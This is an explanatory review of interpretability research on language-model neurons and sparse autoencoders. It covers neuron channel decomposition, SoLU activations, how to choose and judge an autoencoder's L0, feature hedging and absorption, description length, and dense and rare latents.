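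Ablations give causal evidence. When Avrahamy and colleagues removed a channel from the weights that control whether a neuron fires, the neuron became almost silent on inputs that aligned best with that channel and changed little on inputs that aligned best with other channels. Some difference of this kind is likely given how they assigned inputs to channels. They also removed channels from the output weights and had the model generate text from the altered weight vector. The removed channel's tokens became 87 to 90 per cent less frequent. Removing a different channel made them 14 to 24 per cent more frequent on average, with wide variation.

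Combining the channel descriptions also gave useful descriptions of whole neurons. For Llama neurons on moderately strong activations, the combined descriptions beat a leading set of activation-based descriptions in 63 to 69 per cent of comparisons scored by a judge model. On the strongest activations, they nearly tied with descriptions from another method that used both example texts and the raw token list.

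### Where the search fails

A direction can have high kurtosis without being meaningful. The optimiser often settled on directions aligned with "glitch tokens", which appeared too rarely in training and whose vectors have extreme lengths. Such a direction gives the token a very large logit, which makes the kurtosis high. ROTATE therefore masks the known glitch tokens before it starts.

Maximising kurtosis is not enough by itself either. FastICA, an older algorithm, also extracts high-kurtosis directions one at a time. Avrahamy and colleagues ran it on the token embeddings most and least similar to a neuron's weights, in the two Gemma layers from the table. Its faithfulness was 0.25 and its completeness 0.18, no better than chance, and it found only a few of the directions that ROTATE found. A simpler method, which repeatedly took the top 50 tokens from the raw projection and masked them,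 scored 0.10 and 0.04. ROTATE's success therefore depends on the details of its search, including the penalty that keeps each channel close to the neuron's weights.

The gains may also be smaller in early layers, where neurons have less to do with predicting particular tokens. In Llama, faithfulness rose from about 0.50 in layers 4 and 8 to 0.71 in layer 18, but in Gemma it stayed between 0.43 and 0.47 from layer 2 to layer 24.

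Some neurons have important effects that no list of tokens would show. Gurnee and colleagues found one in the last layer of GPT2-medium whose output weights were among the largest in the model but had almost no direct effect on the logits. When they increased its activation, the final normalisation step shrank all the logits together, which made the model less certain of its prediction but barely changed the tokens' ranking. Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge that ROTATE isn't designed to find functions like this.

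### Making neurons fire sparsely

If selective neurons fire sparsely, perhaps a network that encourages sparse firing will have more of them. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2022 by replacing the usual activation function, GELU, with a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

The softmax makes the neurons in a layer compete. The input (4, 0, 0, 0) comes out almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature therefore keeps nearly all its strength if it aligns with one neuron, but loses most of it if it is spread over many.

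By itself, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones that were 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after it restored performance. To test whether SoLU made neurons easier to understand, some members of the team examined 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model at each of five sizes, without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes per neuron looking at the texts that activated it most, and marked it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest activations.

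In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35 to about 60 per cent. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the share was 42 per cent with SoLU and 33 per cent without it. With 60 neurons in each group, that difference is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the 16-layer baseline and SoLU models, so the activation function may not account for all of the improvement.

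The LayerNorm also lets through some of the information that SoLU suppresses. If SoLU makes a layer's activations small by suppressing a feature spread across many neurons, the LayerNorm scales them up again. Elhage and colleagues looked for this effect in a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand examples by hand and found that weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and not blinded, but the result fits the theory that SoLU makes some features easier to see while hiding others in small activations.

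The team later added a warning to the paper, saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure of interpretability. Looking at the strongest activations shows only whether a neuron is monosemantic when it fires strongly, and they no longer expected this to reliably indicate whether it is monosemantic when it fires more weakly.

Kurtosis has the same weakness, because it depends on fourth powers, which small activations barely affect. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 for a concept on 1 per cent of inputs, and 0.1 for unrelated reasons on another 10 per cent. Ten of every eleven times it fires, it is responding to something other than the concept. Its kurtosis is still 82, not much below the 98 of a neuron that fires only for the concept.

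Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, avoided the problem by building artificial data from 512 known features. They could then activate one feature at a time and measure a neuron's response to each:

$$r = \frac{\text{response to the feature that activates the neuron most}}{\text{sum of its positive responses to all features}}$$

This statistic also measures concentration, but across separate features rather than inputs, so a value of 1 does mean that the neuron responds to only one feature. Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In the network with the most, 503 of the 512 features each had exactly one neuron dedicated to them. A network's loss therefore doesn't determine how monosemantic its neurons are.

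The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which keep a neuron inactive unless its input is strong. Gurnee and colleagues later found large negative biases in universal neurons too. Starting training with negative biases reliably produced more monosemantic neurons in the simplest task, but a harder task also required other changes to training. Jermyn and colleagues also tried SoLU, but it behaved so differently that they stopped without a clear result.

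By 2023, Anthropic had moved from redesigning neurons to finding features in ordinary ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. It also examined examples across the full range of activation strengths, not just the strongest.

More recent work suggests that researchers may have given up on ordinary neurons too soon. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that make a verb agree with its subject. Earlier comparisons had used the output of the feed-forward layers, where the axes have no special role. Using the neurons inside those layers made the necessary set about 100 times smaller, and a better attribution method closed the remaining gap with SAE latents. About 200 neurons reproduced almost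 all of the model's preference for the correct verb when every other neuron was set to its average. Arora and colleagues chose these neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, so the result doesn't depend on whether their activations have heavy tails.

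## Setting and reading the L0 of a sparse autoencoder

The L0 of an SAE is the average number of latents active per token. Researchers largely choose this number, whereas they measure a neuron's kurtosis. Most papers have treated the choice as a trade-off in which a lower L0 gives a simpler but less accurate account of each token. Newer experiments suggest that some values are wrong because they make the SAE learn directions that don't match the network's features.

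### How each design sets L0

| Design | What the researcher sets | Which latents are active |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | λ, the price of total activity | any with a positive value |
| TopK | *k* | the *k* largest on each token |
| BatchTopK | *k* | the largest *b* × *k* in a batch of *b* tokens |
| JumpReLU | λ, the price of each active latent | any above its own learned threshold |

TopK fixes L0 exactly. BatchTopK fixes only the average, so a token with many features can have more active latents than a token with few, and the average can be a fraction such as 1.8. With the other two designs, researchers have to adjust λ until they get the L0 they want.

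L1 is a poor stand-in for L0 because it charges for how strongly a latent fires as well as for whether it fires. Suppose a token contains one feature of strength *m*, and the dictionary has exactly the right direction for it, with a length of 1. If the latent takes the value *z*, the loss is

$$(m - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

which is smallest at $z = m - \lambda/2$. So even a perfect dictionary under-reports every feature by λ/2. If λ is 1, a feature of strength 2 comes out as 1.5, and any feature weaker than 0.5 disappears. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes this shrinkage as a systematic underestimate of how strongly features are present. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, latents in SAEs trained on the small model Pythia-70M lost up to about 25 per cent of their magnitude at an L0 of about 22.

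L1 also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Halving every latent and doubling every direction in the dictionary halves L1 but leaves the reconstruction and L0 unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) describes two remedies. Researchers can fix the length of every direction at 1 or multiply each latent by the length of its direction before summing, but neither remedy prevents shrinkage.

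JumpReLU, their own design, does prevent it. In an ordinary ReLU SAE, the encoder's bias affects both whether a latent fires and how strongly. When a feature is absent, its latent's input is low but sometimes still positive, which causes false alarms. Lowering the bias removes the false alarms but also weakens the correct detections. JumpReLU instead gives each latent a threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it stay as they are. The penalty can then be L0 itself:

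$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

L0 is a count, so a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves it unchanged, and gradient descent can't use it directly to adjust the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead use the average loss over many inputs, which changes smoothly. Raising a threshold slightly switches the latent off on the few inputs where it was just above the threshold. On each of these inputs, the sparsity penalty falls by λ, but the reconstruction error usually rises. Training estimates both effects from inputs close to the threshold, and the threshold settles where they balance. λ is therefore the reduction in error that a latent must provide at its threshold to stay active.

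### The usual plot

Researchers who propose a new SAE design usually train it at several values of L0 and plot reconstruction error against L0, with a curve for each design. Readers infer that the design with the lowest curve is the best, since it reconstructs activations more accurately with the same number of active latents. The plot also suggests that any reasonably low L0 is acceptable, and that the choice depends on how much error a researcher will tolerate.

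Rajamanoharan and colleagues made this comparison with SAEs of about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B. At a given L0, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK, and often slightly better. But randomly chosen latents from the designs were similarly interpretable when examined by hand and scored automatically.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that the plot can lead researchers to reject a correct SAE. They built artificial activations from known features at right angles to one another. The "true L0" is the average number of these features active on an input.

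In the larger of their two main experiments, there were 50 features in 100 dimensions and the true L0 was 11. The features tended to occur together or apart according to a random pattern of correlations. BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents gave these results:

- With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the features exactly.
- With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features, and the latents for the most frequent features were the worst.
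- With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct but others mixed features.

They then took the correct dictionary, limited it to an L0 of 5, and compared it with the SAE trained at 5. On 100,000 new samples, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary. On a plot of error against L0, the correct dictionary would therefore look much worse than one in which every latent was wrong. The same was true at other values of L0 below 11.

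The correct dictionary reconstructs inputs poorly because an average input has 11 active features and the dictionary can use only five latents, so it omits the other six features. The trained SAE also uses five latents, but each contains parts of other features that are likely to be present, so it recovers some of what the correct dictionary omits.

### Why mixing reduces the error

The smaller experiment shows the mixing more clearly. It had five features in 20 dimensions. Each feature was active on 40 per cent of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. Feature 0 was positively correlated with the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started another SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for features 1 to 4 each acquired a positive component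 of feature 0 but no component of one another's features.

The same latents acquired a negative component of feature 0 when the correlations were negative, and no component of it when there was no correlation. Negative mixing could be common in language models, because most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a little "minus Harry Potter". They suspect that such mixtures help explain why steering a model by adding a latent's direction to its activations often gives disappointing results.

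An example from the paper with two features and one permitted latent shows why mixing features can reduce reconstruction error. Feature 1 is active alone on 40 per cent of inputs, both features are active on another 40 per cent, and neither is active on the rest. Every active feature has a strength of 1. If latent 1 points exactly along feature 1, it reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses feature 2 in the second, for an average error of 0.4. If it points along a mixture of 0.6 parts feature 1 to 0.4 parts feature 2, the error is 0.31 when feature 1 is alone and 0.08 when both are active, which lowers the average to 0.15.

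Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove a more general result for SAEs without biases. When two features are active but only the first one's latent fires, tilting that latent slightly towards the second feature recovers part of it and reduces the error in proportion to the tilt. The extra error on other inputs is proportional to the square of the tilt, so a small enough tilt always reduces the total error. The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum of the error, and gradient descent will move away from it.

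This proof requires that some inputs have more active features than the SAE has active latents. An ordinary TopK SAE can meet this condition even when *k* equals the true L0. If the five features in the small experiment were independent, 32 per cent of inputs would have three or more active features, and a TopK SAE with a *k* of 2 would have to leave out at least one feature on each of those inputs. BatchTopK can use fewer latents on inputs with few active features and more on inputs with many. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their results to apply to TopK but did not test TopK separately.

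The proof doesn't explain the negative mixing, although the paper suggests otherwise. Both features have positive strengths when they are active, so the proof predicts only a positive tilt. The negative mixing probably comes from the bias that real SAEs add to every reconstruction. If the bias contains some of feature 0 to make up for the times when that feature's latent doesn't fire, it will add too much of feature 0 on inputs where the feature is unusually rare. A latent that fires on those inputs can correct this with a negative component of feature 0. The same reasoning explains why uncorrelated features did not mix.

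Starting training with too low an L0 also causes errors that persist after the L0 is raised. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training the 50-feature SAE at an L0 of 20 and gradually lowered it to 11, it still learned the correct features. When they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents remained wrong. A researcher who wants to adjust L0 during training should therefore start high.

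They regard all this as a form of feature hedging, a term from earlier work on SAEs with too few latents. If the dictionary is too small or too few latents may fire, an SAE can't represent every feature separately, and it can reduce its error by mixing correlated ones. An SAE with a narrow dictionary mixes correlated features even at the right L0, and an SAE can miss the true features for other reasons.

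### Looking for the right L0 in a language model

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the dictionary itself. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions will be more alike than they should be. Decoder pairwise cosine similarity measures this. For a dictionary of *h* directions $d_1, \dots, d_h$, it is the average absolute cosine over all pairs:

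$$c_{\mathrm{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert$$

For example, if two otherwise perpendicular directions of length 1 each have a component of 0.3 along the same third feature, the cosine between them is 0.09. In the 50-feature experiment, the average was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum was also at 11 for JumpReLU SAEs, and remained roughly there when the features overlapped in 40 dimensions. With only 25 latents, the minimum moved to about 7.6, which is the average number of active features among the 25 most frequent. The right L0 therefore depends on the dictionary size as well as the network.

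They next trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, pairwise similarity rose sharply when L0 was too low. It had a clear minimum in Llama, but in layer 5 of Gemma it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 that included its lowest point. The "elbow", just above the L0 values where similarity rises sharply, was at about 200 in both models. The SAEs also did best on a set of more than 100 sparse probing tasks at around that L0.

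The agreement with probing is the most important evidence, because probing uses labels that neither L0 nor pairwise similarity depends on. The artificial experiments supported using the minimum of the curve, but the recommendation for language models relies on its elbow, which researchers have to judge by eye. Without the probing results, it would be harder to justify choosing an L0 of 200 over other values in the flat region of Gemma's curve.

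Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend pairwise similarity mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low, and as one signal among several. It agrees less well with probing at high L0. In layer 12 of Gemma, similarity was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK but between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU, which also did much better on probing at high L0. They tested only a few layers and considered only features that correspond to single directions. They also tried using the measure to adjust L0 automatically during training, which worked well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

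There may be no single correct L0. At an L0 of 750, some latents in Gemma seemed cleaner than at 200, while others seemed to mix more features. The researchers suspect that the same L0 was too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU may work better here because each latent has its own threshold.

If an L0 of about 200 is right for these models, many public SAEs are too sparse. Most of the SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue, had an L0 below 100. The comparison is approximate because the catalogue includes different models and dictionary sizes.

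Their benchmark SynthSAEBench gives further reason to doubt the usual plot. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on data with four times as many known features and a true L0 of 34. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time and subtract each from the input before picking the next, had the best reconstruction at every L0 compared but matched the true features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs, which also require smaller portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own, had the best latents despite poor reconstruction. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the features less well, because they were fitting the overlap between features rather than the features.

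In the benchmark, raising L0 also increased recall, the share of a feature's appearances on which its latent fires, but lowered precision, the share of a latent's firings on which the feature is present. The best SAE scored about 0.88 on F1, which combines precision and recall. Simple classifiers trained on the same activations with the correct labels scored 0.97, so the activations contained enough information to detect the features more accurately than the SAEs did.

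### Feature absorption

Low recall can mislead a reader who looks only at the texts on which a latent fires. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 59. One latent appeared to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most such tokens but not on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead.

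To test whether the second latent had taken over the first-letter information, they asked the model to name the first letter of each word and ablated latents one at a time. On "short", ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. After they removed from that latent the direction that a trained classifier used to recognise an initial S, ablating what was left no longer had a significant effect. The "short" latent therefore carried the information that the word starts with S, and someone monitoring the "starts with S" latent would have missed it.

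This is the same kind of absorption as in the example of "mammal" and "pig". The word "short" always starts with S, so one latent can cover both facts and save an activation. In an artificial version, a general feature is active on 25 per cent of inputs and a specific one on 5 per cent, always together with the general one. With a separate latent for each feature, the average number active is 0.30. If the general latent is inactive whenever the specific one fires, the average is 0.25. L1 also falls, because on an input with both features at strength 1, two separate latents have a total activity of 2, while a single latent pointing along their sum has √2, about 1.4. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on such data with an L1 penalty, and it learned this second arrangement. It learned the features correctly when they were independent.

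Hedging and absorption both put more than one feature into a latent, but they occur under different conditions. Hedging happens when an SAE has too few latents, or too few active ones, and only requires the features to be correlated. Absorption happens when one feature implies another, and it can occur even with perfect reconstruction. Both are possible in the earlier example, which has two features and allows one active latent, because feature 2 never occurs without feature 1. The mixed latent reduced the error to 0.15, but the SAE could reduce it to zero through absorption, with latent 2 pointing along the sum of both features and latent 1 aligned with feature 1 alone.

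Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in SAEs with a lower L0 or more latents. This complicates the choice of dictionary size, since a wider dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption. Pairwise similarity is unlikely to reveal absorption, which mostly affects pairs of a general latent and one of its specific cases, a tiny fraction of all pairs.

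These rates are probably underestimates. The test counts a case only if the general latent is completely silent and one other latent has a much larger effect than the rest. It also can't be used after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information to another token. Karvonen and colleagues extended the measure to cases where the general latent is only partly silent or several latents share the missing feature.

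The first-letter results also conflict with the recommendation of an L0 near 200. The best single latents for each letter came from SAEs with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warn against inferring an optimal L0 from these averages, because the results vary by letter. The first-letter test also uses only one latent for each concept, whereas the probing tests on layer 12 of Gemma let a classifier combine 16. A concept spread over several imperfect latents could therefore do well in the probing tests but badly in the first-letter test. The best L0 may depend on whether a researcher needs individual latents to be reliable or only needs a few latents together to contain the information.

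### Adding more pressure towards sparsity

The number of active latents doesn't fully determine how interpretable they are. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, kept *k* fixed in TopK SAEs and added a further sparsity penalty. They trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on the outputs of three image models, and tried two kinds of penalty on the activations before the selection step:

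- an L1 penalty on the latents that TopK is about to discard, so that a latent is either among the strongest or close to silent;
- a penalty on the ratio L1/L2 over all the latents, which concentrates activity in fewer of them.

The monosemanticity score used to judge the results is the average similarity between the images that activate a latent, with more weight on strong activations. The penalty on discarded latents raised this score in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and *k*, with almost no change in reconstruction. The gains ranged from 0.008 (0.586 to 0.594) to 0.101 (0.189 to 0.290). The L1/L2 penalty usually raised the score too, but by less, and it made almost no difference for one model.

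The score has two weaknesses as evidence. Jacquier and colleagues chose each penalty's strength by maximising the same score on separate validation images, and they measured similarity with the model whose outputs the SAE was reconstructing. A check with human labels is more convincing. In every case, the penalty on discarded latents raised the share of a latent's activating images that belonged to its most common class, for example from 24 to 38 per cent in one model at a *k* of 32.

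The L1/L2 penalty concentrated the activations, making the largest larger and the rest much smaller. The other penalty hardly changed the activations that TopK kept, yet it improved monosemanticity more. Among SAEs with the same L0, those with more concentrated activations are therefore not necessarily more interpretable. Concentration did help with classification. When Jacquier and colleagues kept only the strongest few latents on each image, a classifier needed fewer of them to identify the image's class if the activations were more concentrated, although all the SAEs eventually reached about the same accuracy.

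The penalties apply only to latents that TopK selects at least once in a batch of images. This restriction is necessary because a latent that is never selected doesn't contribute to the reconstruction, so a penalty can only make it less likely to activate. Without the restriction, the number of dead latents in one SAE rose from 40 to 2,514.

Roy, Misra and Singh (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, report much worse results from pushing sparsity further. They attached SAEs to a network that reconstructs simple artificial images, and lowered *k* from 500 to 50 during training. In a dictionary of 8,192 latents, the share of dead latents rose from 1 to 34 per cent on one dataset and from 5 to 63 per cent on a more complex one. On the more complex dataset, the number of latents carrying substantial information about a single image property, such as shape or colour,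 fell from 905 to 328. An L1 penalty left 91 per cent of latents dead, though it also produced sparser activity. Reconstruction error stayed stable throughout, and another 100 rounds of training revived few or none of the dead latents.

Roy and colleagues conclude that this collapse is intrinsic to sparsification, but results from Jacquier and colleagues make that hard to accept as a general claim. Their ordinary TopK SAEs had dictionaries of the same size and an even lower *k* of 32, but no more than 196 dead latents. The two studies used different data and training methods, and either difference could explain the gap. Roy and colleagues' experiment does show that reconstruction error can remain steady while most of a dictionary's latents die, which is another reason not to rely on reconstruction error alone.

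In the image experiments, monosemanticity was higher at a *k* of 32 than at 64 or 128, with or without the new penalties. However, the score is based only on the images on which a latent fires. If absorption stopped a "dog" latent from firing on any poodle, the remaining images would be more alike and the score would probably rise, even though the latent missed more dogs. An argument for a lower L0 therefore also needs a measure of recall.

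### Description length as an alternative

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing L0 and dictionary size together, by asking which SAE gives the shortest description of the activations at a given accuracy. Suppose we want to send a token's activations to somebody who already has the dictionary. For each active latent, we have to send its strength, which takes *B* bits, and which of the *D* latents it is, which takes $\log_2 D$ bits. The total is at most about

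$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

Lowering L0 reduces the number of latents needed to describe each activation. But keeping the same accuracy with fewer latents usually takes a larger dictionary, so identifying each latent takes more bits. The total description is shortest at an intermediate L0.

For a public GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits for each active latent's strength, the description takes about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the original 768 activations at the same precision would take 5,376. At the opposite extreme, a dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible 128-token text and an L0 of 1. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for this case, but they appear to have multiplied the bits that identify the latent by the bits for its strength instead of adding them. Their formula gives about 2,006, which is still more than the SAE needs, but by a much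 smaller margin. Such a dictionary is impractical mainly because of its size, which the formula ignores.

They tested the idea on handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with the same reconstruction error. Narrow SAEs with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits, and very wide ones with a low L0 learned something close to whole digits. The SAE with the shortest description learned strokes that several digits could share. The result is attractive, but they judged that strokes were the right parts by looking at the pictures.

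Description length can also discourage an SAE from adding latents for combinations of features. Suppose features A and B are each active on 10 per cent of inputs, independently. An SAE could have one latent for each, or three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both". The three-latent version always has a lower L0, here 0.19 instead of 0.20. But if we count the bits needed to report which latents are active, using the entropy of each latent separately, the two-latent version takes 0.94 bits per input and the three-latent version takes 0.95. If A and B instead occur together on 8 per cent of inputs, the three-latent version takes only 0.69 bits, so a separate latent for the combination is worth having.

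The same calculation doesn't prevent absorption. With the artificial features from the absorption experiment, which are active on 25 and 5 per cent of inputs, two correct latents take 1.10 bits and the absorbed version takes 1.01. The correct version is shorter, at 0.99 bits, only if the code takes account of the hierarchy by reporting the specific latent only when the general one is active. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest SAEs with tree-shaped dictionaries partly because they allow this kind of code.

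Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that description lengths are comparable only between SAEs with nearly the same reconstruction error, and that changing L0 in a dictionary of fixed size changes the error. Researchers can therefore use description length to compare a narrow SAE that has a high L0 with a wide one that has a low L0, but not to choose an L0 once they have fixed the number of latents.

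## Judging a latent by how often it fires

A latent's firing frequency, or density, is the share of tokens on which it is active. The frequencies of all the latents in a dictionary add up to the average L0, so two SAEs can have the same L0 but different distributions of firing frequency. With 16,000 latents and an L0 of 32, every latent could fire on 0.2 per cent of tokens, or 32 latents could fire on every token while the rest are dead.

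*Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of SAE on GPT-2 small, all with an L0 of 32. The median latent fired on 0.43 per cent of tokens in a TopK SAE and on 1.10 per cent in an end-to-end SAE, which learns to preserve the model's output. The median was 0.24 per cent in the paper's own design, the g-SAE, which chooses its *k* active latents partly by their estimated effect on the model's predictions. The medians don't show that the g-SAE had fewer latents that fired on more than 1 per cent of tokens than the other designs, but more that fired on over 10 per cent.

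(These medians come from a sample that probably over-represented active latents. If half of a dictionary of 15,360 latents, the size they used in other comparisons, fired on at least 1.10 per cent of tokens, L0 would be at least 84.)

Three human raters found latents from the g-SAE and the TopK SAE about equally monosemantic, although one median was almost twice the other. They rated the end-to-end latents slightly lower.

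### Cut-offs

Researchers often discard very common and very rare latents before studying the rest. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) uses 205 latents from public SAEs to test methods that write text to activate a given latent. It excludes latents that fire on more than 2 per cent or less than 0.001 per cent of tokens, because results for latents that are almost always on or off could be hard to interpret. This is a sensible way to choose test cases, but it doesn't show that the excluded latents are meaningless.

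A fixed cut-off is stricter for some dictionaries than for others. If L0 stays the same, latents in a dictionary eight times as wide fire one eighth as often on average. Graham and colleagues allowed for this when they sorted latents into groups, defining "low density" as below 0.1 per cent in a Gemma SAE with about 16,000 latents and below 0.012 per cent in a Llama SAE with about 131,000. However, they give only one pair of limits for discarding latents.

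Like lifetime sparsity, firing frequency depends on the text. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) looks for latents specific to one language among those that fire on more than 10 per cent of tokens in at least one language's texts. The 2 per cent cut-off would remove all of these latents on that language's texts, but might keep many of them on a multilingual corpus.

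### Latents that fire on many tokens

A high firing frequency can show that a latent's description is bad. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports a latent that fires on over 96 per cent of tokens, although its description mentions only climate change and its impacts. The description must be wrong or incomplete, but the latent may still do something useful.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents that fire on more than 10 per cent of tokens, which they call dense. To test whether these are accidents of training, they trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, the new SAE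 learned many more dense latents. The results were similar for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, new ones should have appeared in the remaining space. The experiment is therefore good evidence that dense latents come from a particular part of the activations, though it doesn't show that each one has a meaning. The comparison also has a weakness, because dense latents probably account for more variance than the same number of sparse ones, so removing them changes the activations more.

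Dense latents also tend to form antipodal pairs, which point in nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues measure this by comparing latent *i* with every other latent *j*, using both the encoder directions *e* and the decoder directions *d*:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

If both cosines are −0.95, the score is 0.90. Two near-copies would also score highly, but the researchers checked for such pairs and found none. Most latents that fired on more than 30 per cent of tokens scored above 0.9.

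The pairs make sense because a latent's activation can't be negative. If the model stores a quantity that is positive on half of tokens and negative on the other half, an SAE needs one latent for each sign, and each can fire on up to 50 per cent of tokens. Such a quantity may be meaningful even though it isn't sparse.

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma-2-2B into six types. In the table, AUC measures how well one thing predicts another, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction.

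| Type | What the latents follow | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | rank correlation stronger than 0.4 |
| Context binding | the main ideas of the current text | over 75% of the changes caused by steering go the right way |
| Nullspace | directions with little direct effect on the next token | over 20% of the encoder direction's length lies in ten such directions |
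| Alphabet | the first letter of the next token | at least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, share a first character |
| Meaningful word | nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | AUC above 0.75 |
| Principal component | the direction in which activations vary most | cosine above 0.75 |

Causal evidence supports some of these types. Ablating one pair of nullspace latents lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, making the model more certain. The effect was much smaller when the researchers froze the scale of the normalisation step, so the pair seems to work the same way as the neuron Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT2-medium.

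Context-binding latents appear to change their meaning from text to text. One pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards each latent and used a judge model to decide which latent's examples the output resembled. The judge rated 4 per cent of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 71 per cent when they came from other texts. The researchers acknowledge that the pair could instead represent one abstract property that is hard to describe. If the meaning does change, a single description written from many texts will fail even if the latent is useful to the model.

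The alphabet latents show that a frequency cut-off can be arbitrary. In layer 25, only 21 of the 114 alphabet latents were dense. A latent for tokens beginning with R fired on 16 per cent of tokens, while one for tokens beginning with "br" fired on 0.6 per cent. A 2 per cent cut-off would discard the R latent and keep the other, although they have the same kind of function.

More than half of the dense latents remain unexplained. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of these are noisy mixtures of sparse features, but they could not distinguish them from genuine dense features. Some of the classified latents also have no known meaning. The principal-component latents are generally hard to interpret, and ablating some of the nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy. We also have less reason to expect dense latents to line up with individual features, because sparsity helps an SAE choose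 its axes only when features are often absent.

Dense latents may be less interpretable in other kinds of model. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts protein structures, reports that almost none of the latents in a high-frequency band had a crisp interpretation. A high frequency is therefore a good reason to examine a latent more carefully, but not to discard it.

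### Rare and dead latents

Whether a latent counts as dead depends on the sample. Under one common definition, a latent is dead if it doesn't fire over 10 million tokens, while Olmo and colleagues use five batches in a row without firing. A latent that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37 per cent chance of not firing in a sample of that size, so a latent for a very rare concept can look dead.

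Rare latents can be highly interpretable. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found no correlation between how often a latent fired and how well its description predicted when it would fire. One latent, for a raised hemidiaphragm (half of the diaphragm), fired on 159 of 500,000 samples, or 0.03 per cent. Its description predicted these firings with an F1 of 0.97.

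Other evidence suggests that less frequent latents matter less on average. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random seed. They called a latent stable if at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs had a latent pointing in a similar direction, and unstable if at most 5 per cent did. Stable latents fired on 0.44 per cent of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18 per cent. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39 per cent of the unstable latents and 11 per cent of the stable ones.

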